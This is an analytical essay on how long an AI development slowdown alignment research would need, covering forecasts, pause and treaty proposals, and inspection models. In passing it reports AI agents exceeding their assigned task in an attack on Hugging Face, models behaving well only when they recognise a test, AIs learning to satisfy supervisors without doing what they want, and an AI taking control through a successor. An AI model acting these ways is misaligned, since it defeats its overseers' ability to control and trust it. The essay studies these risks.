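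The cases below start in December 2026. The 25-year figure is the length of a serial step in Soares's toy model.

| S (years) | k | A (years) | Time the research takes | Required delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1 | 4 | 25 years | 21 years |
| 25 | 5 | 4 | 5 years | 1 year |
| 25 | 1 | 24 | 25 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 1 | 24 | 10 years | None |

A one-year delay is enough if AI assistance shortens the research to five years, or if researchers work without AI but dangerous AI is 24 years away.

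For human-led research, k is about 1 by definition, so with S at 25 and A at 4, the slowdown needed is about 21 years. Pessimists about AI assistance think k would be close to 1 for any research people could trust, so they get about the same figure for AI-assisted research. Someone who thinks AI assistance could safely raise k to 5 has much less reason to wait for human-led research. In principle, k could even fall below 1 if AI systems produced so much convincing but mistaken work that they slowed researchers down.

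A little AI help matters most when dangerous AI is far away. If S is 25 and A is 24, no delay is needed if AI speeds up the research by just over 4%. If A is 4, AI would have to make the research more than six times as fast to avoid a delay, and if A is 1, 25 times as fast.

Developers could create this delay by slowing down instead of pausing completely. At 16% of their normal speed, four years of progress would take 25 years. At half speed, it would take eight, which adds only four of the 21 extra years.

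### When might dangerous AI arrive?

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has some of the shortest AI timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

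These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, which is the right assumption for A. A forecaster who expected governments to intervene would give a later date, which would already include part of the required delay. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had been unclear about this. Its published materials implied that it had adjusted for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had not.

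Eli Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, which would make A roughly 4. He moved it to 2027 mainly because of a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Before the report, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

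Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because the published report omits some of its most important evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

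Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also brought his forecast forward. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he was saying two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount the forecast slightly.

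The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in April and May 2026. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the panel's definition of AGI was AI that beats the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Including the possibility that AGI comes later or never would push the median back.

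| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Delay if S = 25 and k = 1 | Delay if S = 25 and k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | At least 24 years | At least 4 years |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | 22–23 years | 2–3 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AGI, on its own definition | 2050 | About 1 year | None |

### Why do the forecasts differ so much?

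The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. Mowshowitz points out that forecasters may mean the time until an AI has a particular ability, until it affects the physical world, or until people can no longer change what happens. The last is the most relevant to A, and it could come well before the panel's version of AGI. An AI wouldn't have to be cheap, or good at most office work, to design a successor that took control. Some forecasters don't define their milestone. Lee complains that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* simply predicts "AGI 2027", which will make the prediction hard to score.

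Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as capable as the panel's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think it has roughly an even chance of arriving more than twenty years before the panel's median date.

A more important disagreement is about whether recent trends will continue. In August, the AI Futures Project used a simple model to forecast an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model works like this:

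1. Estimate how much AI speeds up the company's engineers today. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2 times.
2. Subtract 1, which leaves the part of the speed that comes from AI. In this case it is also 1.
3. Estimate how long that part takes to double. Kokotajlo said five months.
4. Work out when it will reach the level of an automated coder, which Kokotajlo put at a speed-up of 20 times, or 19 after subtracting 1.

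Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. This date depends heavily on today's speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up of at most 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times, which may well be too high. With the other numbers unchanged, the lower figure gives May 2029 and the higher one gives September 2027.

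Lifland and colleagues used several other methods in November. One extrapolated "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas, and suggested that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive between July and September 2027. Another extrapolated employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and gave mid-2028. A more elaborate model, in which AI also speeds up its own development, gave February 2027. Most of these methods rely on METR's report or on what Anthropic and its staff say about their own work, so the agreement between the forecasts is less reassuring than it looks. If that evidence is misleading, several will be wrong together.

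In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters should pay more attention to ordinary work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at real tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that take about nine. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam thinks one reason for the gap is that benchmark tasks need clear answers that a computer can score, while real research is much messier.

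A gap of this size wouldn't delay dangerous AI for long if progress stayed exponential. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months, models would close it in about 20 months. More importantly, Naam claims that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had predicted. That would make A longer, but a few months is a short time to judge a trend. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

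Naam uses very little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures. The METR report covers only Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. AI's contribution matters a lot because a company can't increase its spending indefinitely, but AI that improves AI research could keep the acceleration going.

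Past forecasts give some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The panel's median of 2050 looks too late, because it comes from groups that underestimated recent progress and the survey took place before METR's report. However, 18 months of results aren't enough to tell how much too late it is.

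The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that change this much within months are a poor basis for choosing the exact length of a slowdown.

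Averaging the forecasts doesn't help much either. Suppose there is an even chance that dangerous AI is one year away or 24 years away, and that people need 25 years to align it. The required delay is either 24 years or one year, which averages 12.5. If dangerous AI is one year away, a 12.5-year pause leaves researchers 11.5 years short. Mowshowitz says a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

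### How much could AI help shorten the wait?

Kokotajlo's guesses about alignment research are among the few that compare unaided people with AI researchers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said a decade probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research. But he found it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking 100 times as fast, could solve it in a few years. If S is 25 and "a few years" means three, k is about 8.

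A billion researchers thinking 100 times as fast would make the work only eight times as fast, partly because the work involves more than thinking. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. If steps like these took three years regardless of how fast the AIs thought, a 25-year programme would still take at least three years, however much AI labour was available.

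The formula probably overstates how much AI would help, because it applies k from the first day, but people would first have to make the AI systems doing the research trustworthy. Suppose this took five years, during which people also completed five years of the necessary research. If AI then made the remaining 20 years of work five times as fast, the programme would take nine years rather than five. With A at 4, the required delay would rise from one year to five.

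The size of k also depends on when the slowdown starts. If the world halted AI development today, researchers would have only today's models to help them, though they might learn to use them better. Waiting for more capable models could raise k, but it would use up some of the time A represents and might produce a dangerous model before the halt. People who expect AI systems to become trustworthy researchers therefore have a reason to delay the halt, but waiting gains little if k stays near 1.

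METR's report is about making models more capable, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up alignment research. If alignment research received the same 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic, 25 years of work would take just under 15. With A at 1, the required delay would still be almost 14 years. AI systems have done well on alignment faults that a computer can score, but nobody knows how much they would speed up work on the whole problem.

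### What if unaided people can't solve it?

The formula assumes that people will eventually succeed. If the problem is too hard for unaided people, S has no finite value, and no pause will be long enough for them to solve it. A pause might still give them time to produce more capable researchers, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

The most developed proposals involve genetics. Reprogenetics means selecting or changing the genes of future children. One advocate thinks that, in the first generation, it could very likely raise intelligence by two standard deviations and fairly likely by three to six or more. On an IQ test, two standard deviations are 30 points, enough to move an average person into roughly the top 2%. Six are 90 points, which would raise an average person to a level reached by about one person in a billion on the usual bell curve.

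The smaller gains wouldn't produce a new kind of researcher, because there are already well over a hundred million people two standard deviations above average. They might produce many more good researchers, but extra people do little to speed up serial work. Only the largest gains could make an otherwise impossible problem solvable, and they are the least certain. The advocate is mainly unsure whether the effects of many helpful genes would keep adding up or run into diminishing returns. Even a very high test score wouldn't guarantee the judgement that alignment theory seems to need.

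Another supporter of enhancement thinks this kind of genetic engineering is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades, but the children would then have to grow up. If the technique took 20 years to develop and the children started serious research at 23, the age at which Heisenberg made his breakthrough, they would begin around the end of 2069. If they needed ten more years to solve alignment, the whole process would take 53 years, and with A at 4 the world would need a 49-year delay. Ordinary researchers would finish sooner unless they needed more than 53 years or couldn't solve the problem at all.

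Enhancing adults would avoid most of the wait. With the same 20 years of development and ten years of research, the required delay would be 26 years. But the supporter who is optimistic about engineering embryos thinks adults would be much harder to enhance, and now considers their own earlier published proposal far too optimistic because it would take major breakthroughs in editing genes and in getting the edits to where they are needed. The supporter still thinks the idea is worth pursuing and is starting an organisation that will spend a year looking at possible methods.

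Brain–computer interfaces might be another way to enhance adults. One reader of the AI 2040 scenario suggested they could raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations. An AI 2040 author didn't expect such a large effect, and the advocate of reprogenetics wasn't optimistic about interfaces either.

AI systems might speed up the biological research without anyone having to trust them with alignment, since biologists could check many of the results in experiments. That could shorten the time needed to develop the enhancement methods, but not the 23 years of growing up. The enhanced researchers would still have to align the first superintelligence without having seen one fail. They might reason much better from limited evidence, but nobody can estimate how much that would improve their chances.

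## Which slowdown proposals would give that much time, and could they last?

If alignment needs 25 years of serial work and dangerous AI is four years away, people working without AI would need a delay of about 21 years. Of the main proposals, only the treaty that MIRI's staff drafted and the AI Futures Project's Plan S would allow that much. The others would add one to ten years, which would be enough only if AI systems did a large part of the research.

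| Proposal | Extra time | Level at which AI is held | Who does the alignment research | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's pacing (September and November 2026) | A year or two | None; models keep improving, but more slowly | AI companies, with help from their models | No set end |
| AI Futures Project's domestic options (August 2026) | About a year | None, except during a temporary pause | AI companies, with help from their models | When the American lead runs out |
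| Plan A (July 2026) | Ten years, from 2030 to 2040 | Top human experts, from 2035 | People at first, then increasingly AI systems | Development restarts in 2040 |
| Plan S (July 2026) | More than 25 years | Not worked out in detail | Mostly people | Left open |
| MIRI's draft treaty (November 2025) | Possibly decades | Below AI that could automate AI research | Mostly people, with existing models as tools | When people can build superintelligence safely |

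### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that spending more on safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two main reasons were that AI systems were starting to help build their successors and that AI agents had gone far beyond their assigned task in the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

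He proposed three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

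Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight, so he seems to expect quick results from experiments. If dangerous AI is four years away, researchers would have five or six years in total. To fit 25 years of serial work into that time, AI would have to make the research four to five times as fast. His proposal therefore makes sense as a way to give AI-assisted alignment more time, but it would do little for researchers working without AI.

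Amodei's (2026) second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, is about legislation but also describes what Anthropic is already doing voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, one of Amodei's five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He thinks Amodei is relying on good management and moderate caution to make the risks acceptable.

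In August 2026, the AI Futures Project listed some options that the United States could adopt by itself. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four:

- Companies temporarily stop improving frontier models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
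- Companies do AI research only with models that are at least, say, nine months old.
- Outside assessors estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from each company's work, and the government caps it at, for example, 1% a month.

The last option is less strict than it sounds, because if three companies all ran at the cap, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 30% a year. The AI Futures Project thinks these measures could delay progress by about a year before a rival country caught up.

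### Plan A and its longer alternative

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't intervened. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, but they do think people can delay it until the world is ready.

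In the plan described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities.

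This would leave people working without AI well short of the time they need. From December 2026, they would have about eight years before the pause. If they completed eight of the 25 years of serial work by then, 17 years of work would remain for a five-year pause. AI systems would have to make the remaining work go 3.4 times as fast to finish it in that time. Kokotajlo's guess about what aligned AI researchers could achieve implied a factor of about eight, so if he is right, five years might well be enough.

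The plan's weakness is that governments would have to let AI reach the level of top experts before the pause. Someone who thinks such systems would already be too dangerous to use, or too untrustworthy to do alignment research, would want to stop much sooner. But stopping sooner would give up the AI workforce that makes a ten-year delay look sufficient.

Plan S is for people who want to stop sooner. The scenario describes it in less detail than Plan A and gives it a deliberately ambiguous ending. In the discussion below the announcement, one of the team called it a serious proposal and said it "might even be better than Plan A". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses MIRI's draft treaty as its example of Plan S, so the two are nearly the same proposal.

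### A halt that could last decades

Scher and colleagues would stop AI development before AI could automate AI research. Their draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about five times that many to train an open model, gpt-oss-120B. Companies would also need approval for smaller runs above 10²² operations.

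The proposal for a halt that lasts until people can develop superintelligence safely comes closest to giving human-led alignment the time it supposedly needs. Researchers would still have today's AI systems, though, so to keep the research human-led they would have to choose not to rely on them for the decisive steps.

Some people who want AI to do alignment research also support a slowdown. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes human alignment researchers as "too scarce and slow", but argues that AIs doing this research would need time too.

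### Who would have to take part?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years, unless the two governments also enforced the pause worldwide. Superintelligence might still be some way off at that point, because these estimates cover only the time until someone reaches the level where the paused developers stopped.

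The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about a pause by one country. It estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because the rival can copy a lot from the leader at first, but has less left to copy as the gap closes and then has to rely on its own research.

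In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan turns this idea into a model in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. He adjusted the model to produce that estimate, so it isn't independent evidence. The model does imply that, for both figures to be right, the follower must initially owe about 81% of its progress to the leader. Nobody has measured the true share. If the follower did all its own research and had half as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in six months, as Scher and colleagues expect.

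Whichever estimate is right, one country couldn't give researchers decades by slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition and to use shared technology, access to AI and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in other countries. They think such a coalition could stop or suppress any dangerous project elsewhere.

### Better methods and hidden chips

A limit on computing power gets weaker as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that improvements cut this requirement by two-thirds every year. It would fall to the draft's limit in a little over four years. If restrictions on research slowed those improvements to a fifth of their speed, the same fall would take about 21 years. A halt lasting decades therefore has to restrict research as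 well as computing power.

Officials could also lower the limit over time, as the draft allows, though this would affect more ordinary research. Enforcement is the harder problem. Inspectors can count chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers, but ideas are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

A commenter on Plan A thought researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that companies and academics would then publish it. The commenter wanted governments to restrict publication, as they do for nuclear weapons and military radar. Another participant replied that around 90% of improvements in methods depend on large amounts of computing power, so such a breakthrough would be much harder for a small group.

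Secrecy is also risky, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew about an extremely efficient method, either could use it without the other finding out. Publishing the method would spread the danger, but at least both sides would know about it. One of Plan A's authors also worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A calls for openness about AI research while trying to slow improvements in methods, and it isn't clear that any agreement could achieve both for decades.

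Hidden chips may be easier to deal with. The draft bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for larger collections by tracing supply chains and checking electricity use, but they might miss some. A secret project with 100,000 chips wouldn't give a country much of an advantage under Plan A, where companies openly run far larger data centres, but it could matter a great deal under a version of Plan S in which governments had dismantled the chip industry.

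### Why not plan for a much longer pause?

According to a commenter, Plan A expects any slowdown treaty to fall apart eventually, after which countries would go back to racing. That is a reason to finish alignment while the treaty still holds. For example, a treaty with a 3% chance of collapsing each year has about a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 47% chance of lasting 25. With a 5% annual chance of collapse, those figures fall to 60% and 28%.

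The longer pause could still be the better choice, because a 47% chance of having enough time is better than a 74% chance of a pause that is too short. Researchers might also learn something useful even if the treaty collapsed early. The case for Plan A depends on AI systems being able to finish the work in the shorter time.

An early collapse could also be more dangerous than having no treaty. The AI Futures Project shares Belrose's worry that AI's abilities would jump suddenly when a pause ends. If computing power doubled every six months during a five-year pause, developers would have about a thousand times as much at the end as at the start.

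Supporters of Plan S also have to explain how people would use the extra time. One commenter proposed raising human intelligence. A Plan A author replied that this was only one of several ways to prepare, and that more intelligent people might simply build superintelligence faster. The commenter thought most such people would try to prevent that. The author also doubted that enhancement could reach most of the population within 60 years.

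### A pause that gets easier to break

Even if both countries want a pause, each has to be confident that it could respond in time if the other cheated. Under Gan's model, this may get harder every month. In the model, both countries freeze their AI but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later the follower secretly resumes development, the less time it needs to catch up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months if it resumes after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

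Gan then asks whether inspections could deter cheating. He gives each country a score for four possible outcomes:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats

If inspectors catch cheating in time, the other country restarts development and both end up racing. If the chance of getting caught is 32%, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspectors can therefore remove the incentive to cheat even if they would miss 68% of attempts.

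As the follower gets faster at catching up, inspectors have less time to discover the cheating, so both countries have to spend more on inspections.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspections | Value of the pause after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
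| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Inspections stop being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Plan A's pause is 60 months long.

The general point is more convincing than the date. Gan chose the cost of inspections himself, and he acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, near the end of the 36-month pause in his example. If they cost twice as much, it couldn't begin. A two-month delay in responding to cheating would bring the date forward to month 10.9. If both countries also had to do the same safety research, the date would be later, at month 25.5.

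Cheating also counts as successful in the model once the follower's AI passes the leader's frozen AI. But in Gan's simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI better than top human experts. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

The scores above assume fairly mild risks, and higher risks can make an agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's scenario where racing has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. The follower knows this, so inspections don't deter it. After about six months, safety research has made racing less dangerous and the leader's threat to restart the race becomes believable, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

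In this model, the time needed to catch up shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also froze the supply of computing power would remove the problem. According to commenters, Plan A instead lets computing power grow while holding back better methods. One reader preferred to restrict computing power heavily and let methods improve slowly, and thought this could provide 15 to 30 years in many cases. MIRI's draft restricts research into better chips, but it would track new chips rather than end their production, so its inspectors might still have less time as the years passed.

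### Can anyone promise that a year is enough?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies whether a regulator could promise both to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay progress by no more than 12 months. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. His example goes like this:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as risky as the limit allows.
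2. Researchers would therefore have to halve the risk almost six times.
3. If they used all of a company's computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17 months.
4. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator would allow 12 more, which leaves 30 months altogether.

If safety research were only half as productive, the 17 months would become 34 and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. Companies also need some computing power to develop the model, so the real requirement is stricter.

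Gan suggests that a company could spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow its original development schedule a year late. By then it would have four times as much computing power and would need only an eighth of it to keep to that schedule, leaving the rest for safety. This plan would keep both promises if safety research were at least 69% as productive as he assumes. Below 57%, no plan could keep them. The paper doesn't establish whether they could be kept between those figures.

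Gan bases his assumption about the productivity of safety research on the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that ordinary safety research halves the risk about every eight months. Nobody has measured that rate, and someone who thinks alignment needs a 25-year theoretical advance would reject it. If the research were a quarter as productive, the rule he models for enforcing the monthly limit would delay progress by 52 months.

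He also assumes that what researchers learn from early models will protect people from later ones. If half of that protection were lost, his plan would need safety research to be more productive than he assumes. Pessimists about alignment expect this sort of failure when AI becomes much more capable.

The large benefits of a joint pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* come from the same assumptions. In that paper, a two-year pause lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% in a race to 7%. But this result also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes developing its AI. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until it is finished too, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause is 79%.

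A limit that applied only to American companies could even increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, capping the leader's monthly risk while the follower races raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. Reserving computing power for customers and safety slows the leader more evenly, and one version reduces the chance to 41%. These results are for an imaginary scenario, but they are a good reason not to assume that every domestic slowdown reduces risk.

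### What would restraint cost?

Customers might lose less from restraint than its opponents suppose. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, his plan for keeping both promises with the smallest loss would reduce the value of AI services to customers by about 4% over five years. Most of that loss comes early, and customers would lose about half the value over the first two years. Under the more cautious plan, they would lose 13% over five years and have no service for 30 months.

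Plan A wouldn't feel slow to most people. According to 80,000 Hours, economic output would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. If that's roughly right, the world could change far faster than it ever has, even with the slowdown.

MIRI's halt would require a bigger sacrifice, because people would give up whatever better systems could have done for medicine and science. Scher and colleagues also accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI, that inspections might expose secrets, and that the halt would hurt financial markets. In a discussion of even harsher restrictions, one participant expected a huge stock market crash but thought the effects outside the AI industry would be limited. Expecting such limited effects seems optimistic, given how much companies have invested in AI.

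### Will governments agree to any of it?

Amodei's competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported his first essay. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither fully endorsed the plan. Their companies were still spending heavily on more capable systems.

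The first reactions from governments were much less friendly. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge. The commentary also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

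China's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to combine pacing with tighter limits on chip sales to China, so that China can't overtake the United States during the slowdown. A pause that bound both countries equally would be easier for China to accept, but Amodei wrote in his November essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build AI safely.

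Lifland replied on 1 December that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S.

Pausing first would put the negotiators under pressure, because China would catch up in six months to a year, depending on which estimate is right. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. Human-led alignment research would then have little more time than it has now.

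## Is human-led research worth doing without a slowdown?

Without a long slowdown, people working without AI will probably not finish the research in time. That makes human-led alignment unviable in the sense used so far, but unfinished alignment research might still be useful, depending on what people need it for. Similarly, doctors vaccinated people against smallpox for almost a century before anyone discovered a virus.

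### Staying ahead of each new model

Soares's case for decades of serial work is strongest if alignment requires a complete theory. One of his readers suggested that a less rigorous "craft" of alignment might be good enough for AI at about human level, even if it would fail on a superintelligence. People could then use the aligned AI to help develop alignment methods for the next, more capable AI before building it, and repeat the process. The reader called this "alignment escape velocity".

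Alignment methods have to be ready before each new generation of AI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need nine months to prepare methods for each generation and that the first generation arrives after 12 months. Suppose also that AI then helps developers build each later generation in 20% less time than the one before.

| Generation | Model arrives after | People working alone are ready after | Researchers are ready after, if AI speeds them up equally |
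| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.0 months | 9 months | 9.0 months |
| 2 | 21.6 months | 18 months | 16.2 months |
| 3 | 29.3 months | 27 months | 22.0 months |
| 4 | 35.4 months | 36 months | 26.6 months |
| 5 | 40.3 months | 45 months | 30.3 months |

People working without AI start with a three-month lead but fall behind at the fourth generation. To stay ahead, they would need AI to speed up their own research too, or developers would have to leave more time between generations. The reader thought that in practice escape velocity would probably mean coordinating not to build AI more powerful than people knew how to align. That would be a slowdown, but in total it might be much shorter than the decades a complete theory is said to need.

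Besides the problem of speed, methods that work on one generation of AI systems may fail on the next. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes today's systems in *Import AI 461* as somewhat aligned, and thinks their surprising failures are broadly tolerable because companies have learned to spot and work on them. But Clark thinks people need better methods before AI systems start building large parts of their successors.

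Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, is more worried. He told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level, because all the evidence about current methods comes from models that people can still supervise. A Go program trained against a single weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but would lose badly to a strong one. Irving has noticed the same thing in his own play as an amateur. An AI more capable than its supervisors might similarly learn to satisfy them without doing what they want.

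Irving also gives an example from language models. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team taught it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. Today's models probably carry good behaviour over to new tasks much better than Sparrow did. He accepts that this may keep improving, and that a well-behaved model might help keep its successors well behaved, but he doesn't think people should count on it.

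Another risk is that small errors build up. Westover, Khandelwal and a colleague discuss the Alignment Drift Hypothesis on the blog of the non-profit Redwood Research. Under this hypothesis, if developers' measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable, an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment each time. The three writers don't think this always happens. Developers have a better chance of noticing the drift if they keep finding new ways to measure alignment, and human researchers can help with this without a complete theory. For example, interpretability has already exposed good behaviour that depended on a model recognising that it was being tested.

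Better alignment methods therefore seem worth having, even if they work for only one or two more generations of AI. They could give people a more capable AI they can trust to help, or more time to negotiate a slowdown. But someone who expects the methods to fail suddenly and without warning will value them much less, because the extra generations would only bring the failure closer.

### Giving AI researchers something to finish

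Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that some theoretical research is worthwhile even if people working alone would need decades to make it practical, because what they do finish might help AI systems complete the rest. Once AI systems were capable researchers, people could ask them to continue the most promising lines of work. The better people understood those lines, the better their instructions would be. Without such work to hand over, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study.

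Wentworth gives a related reason for staying with theory in the 2025 update of *The Plan*. If powerful AI is coming soon, he expects to hand over some of the work to AI, but he thinks the main limit will be how well people understand the problem, because they will have to tell real progress from "slop", research that only looks good. He therefore plans to keep working on the foundations until very late.

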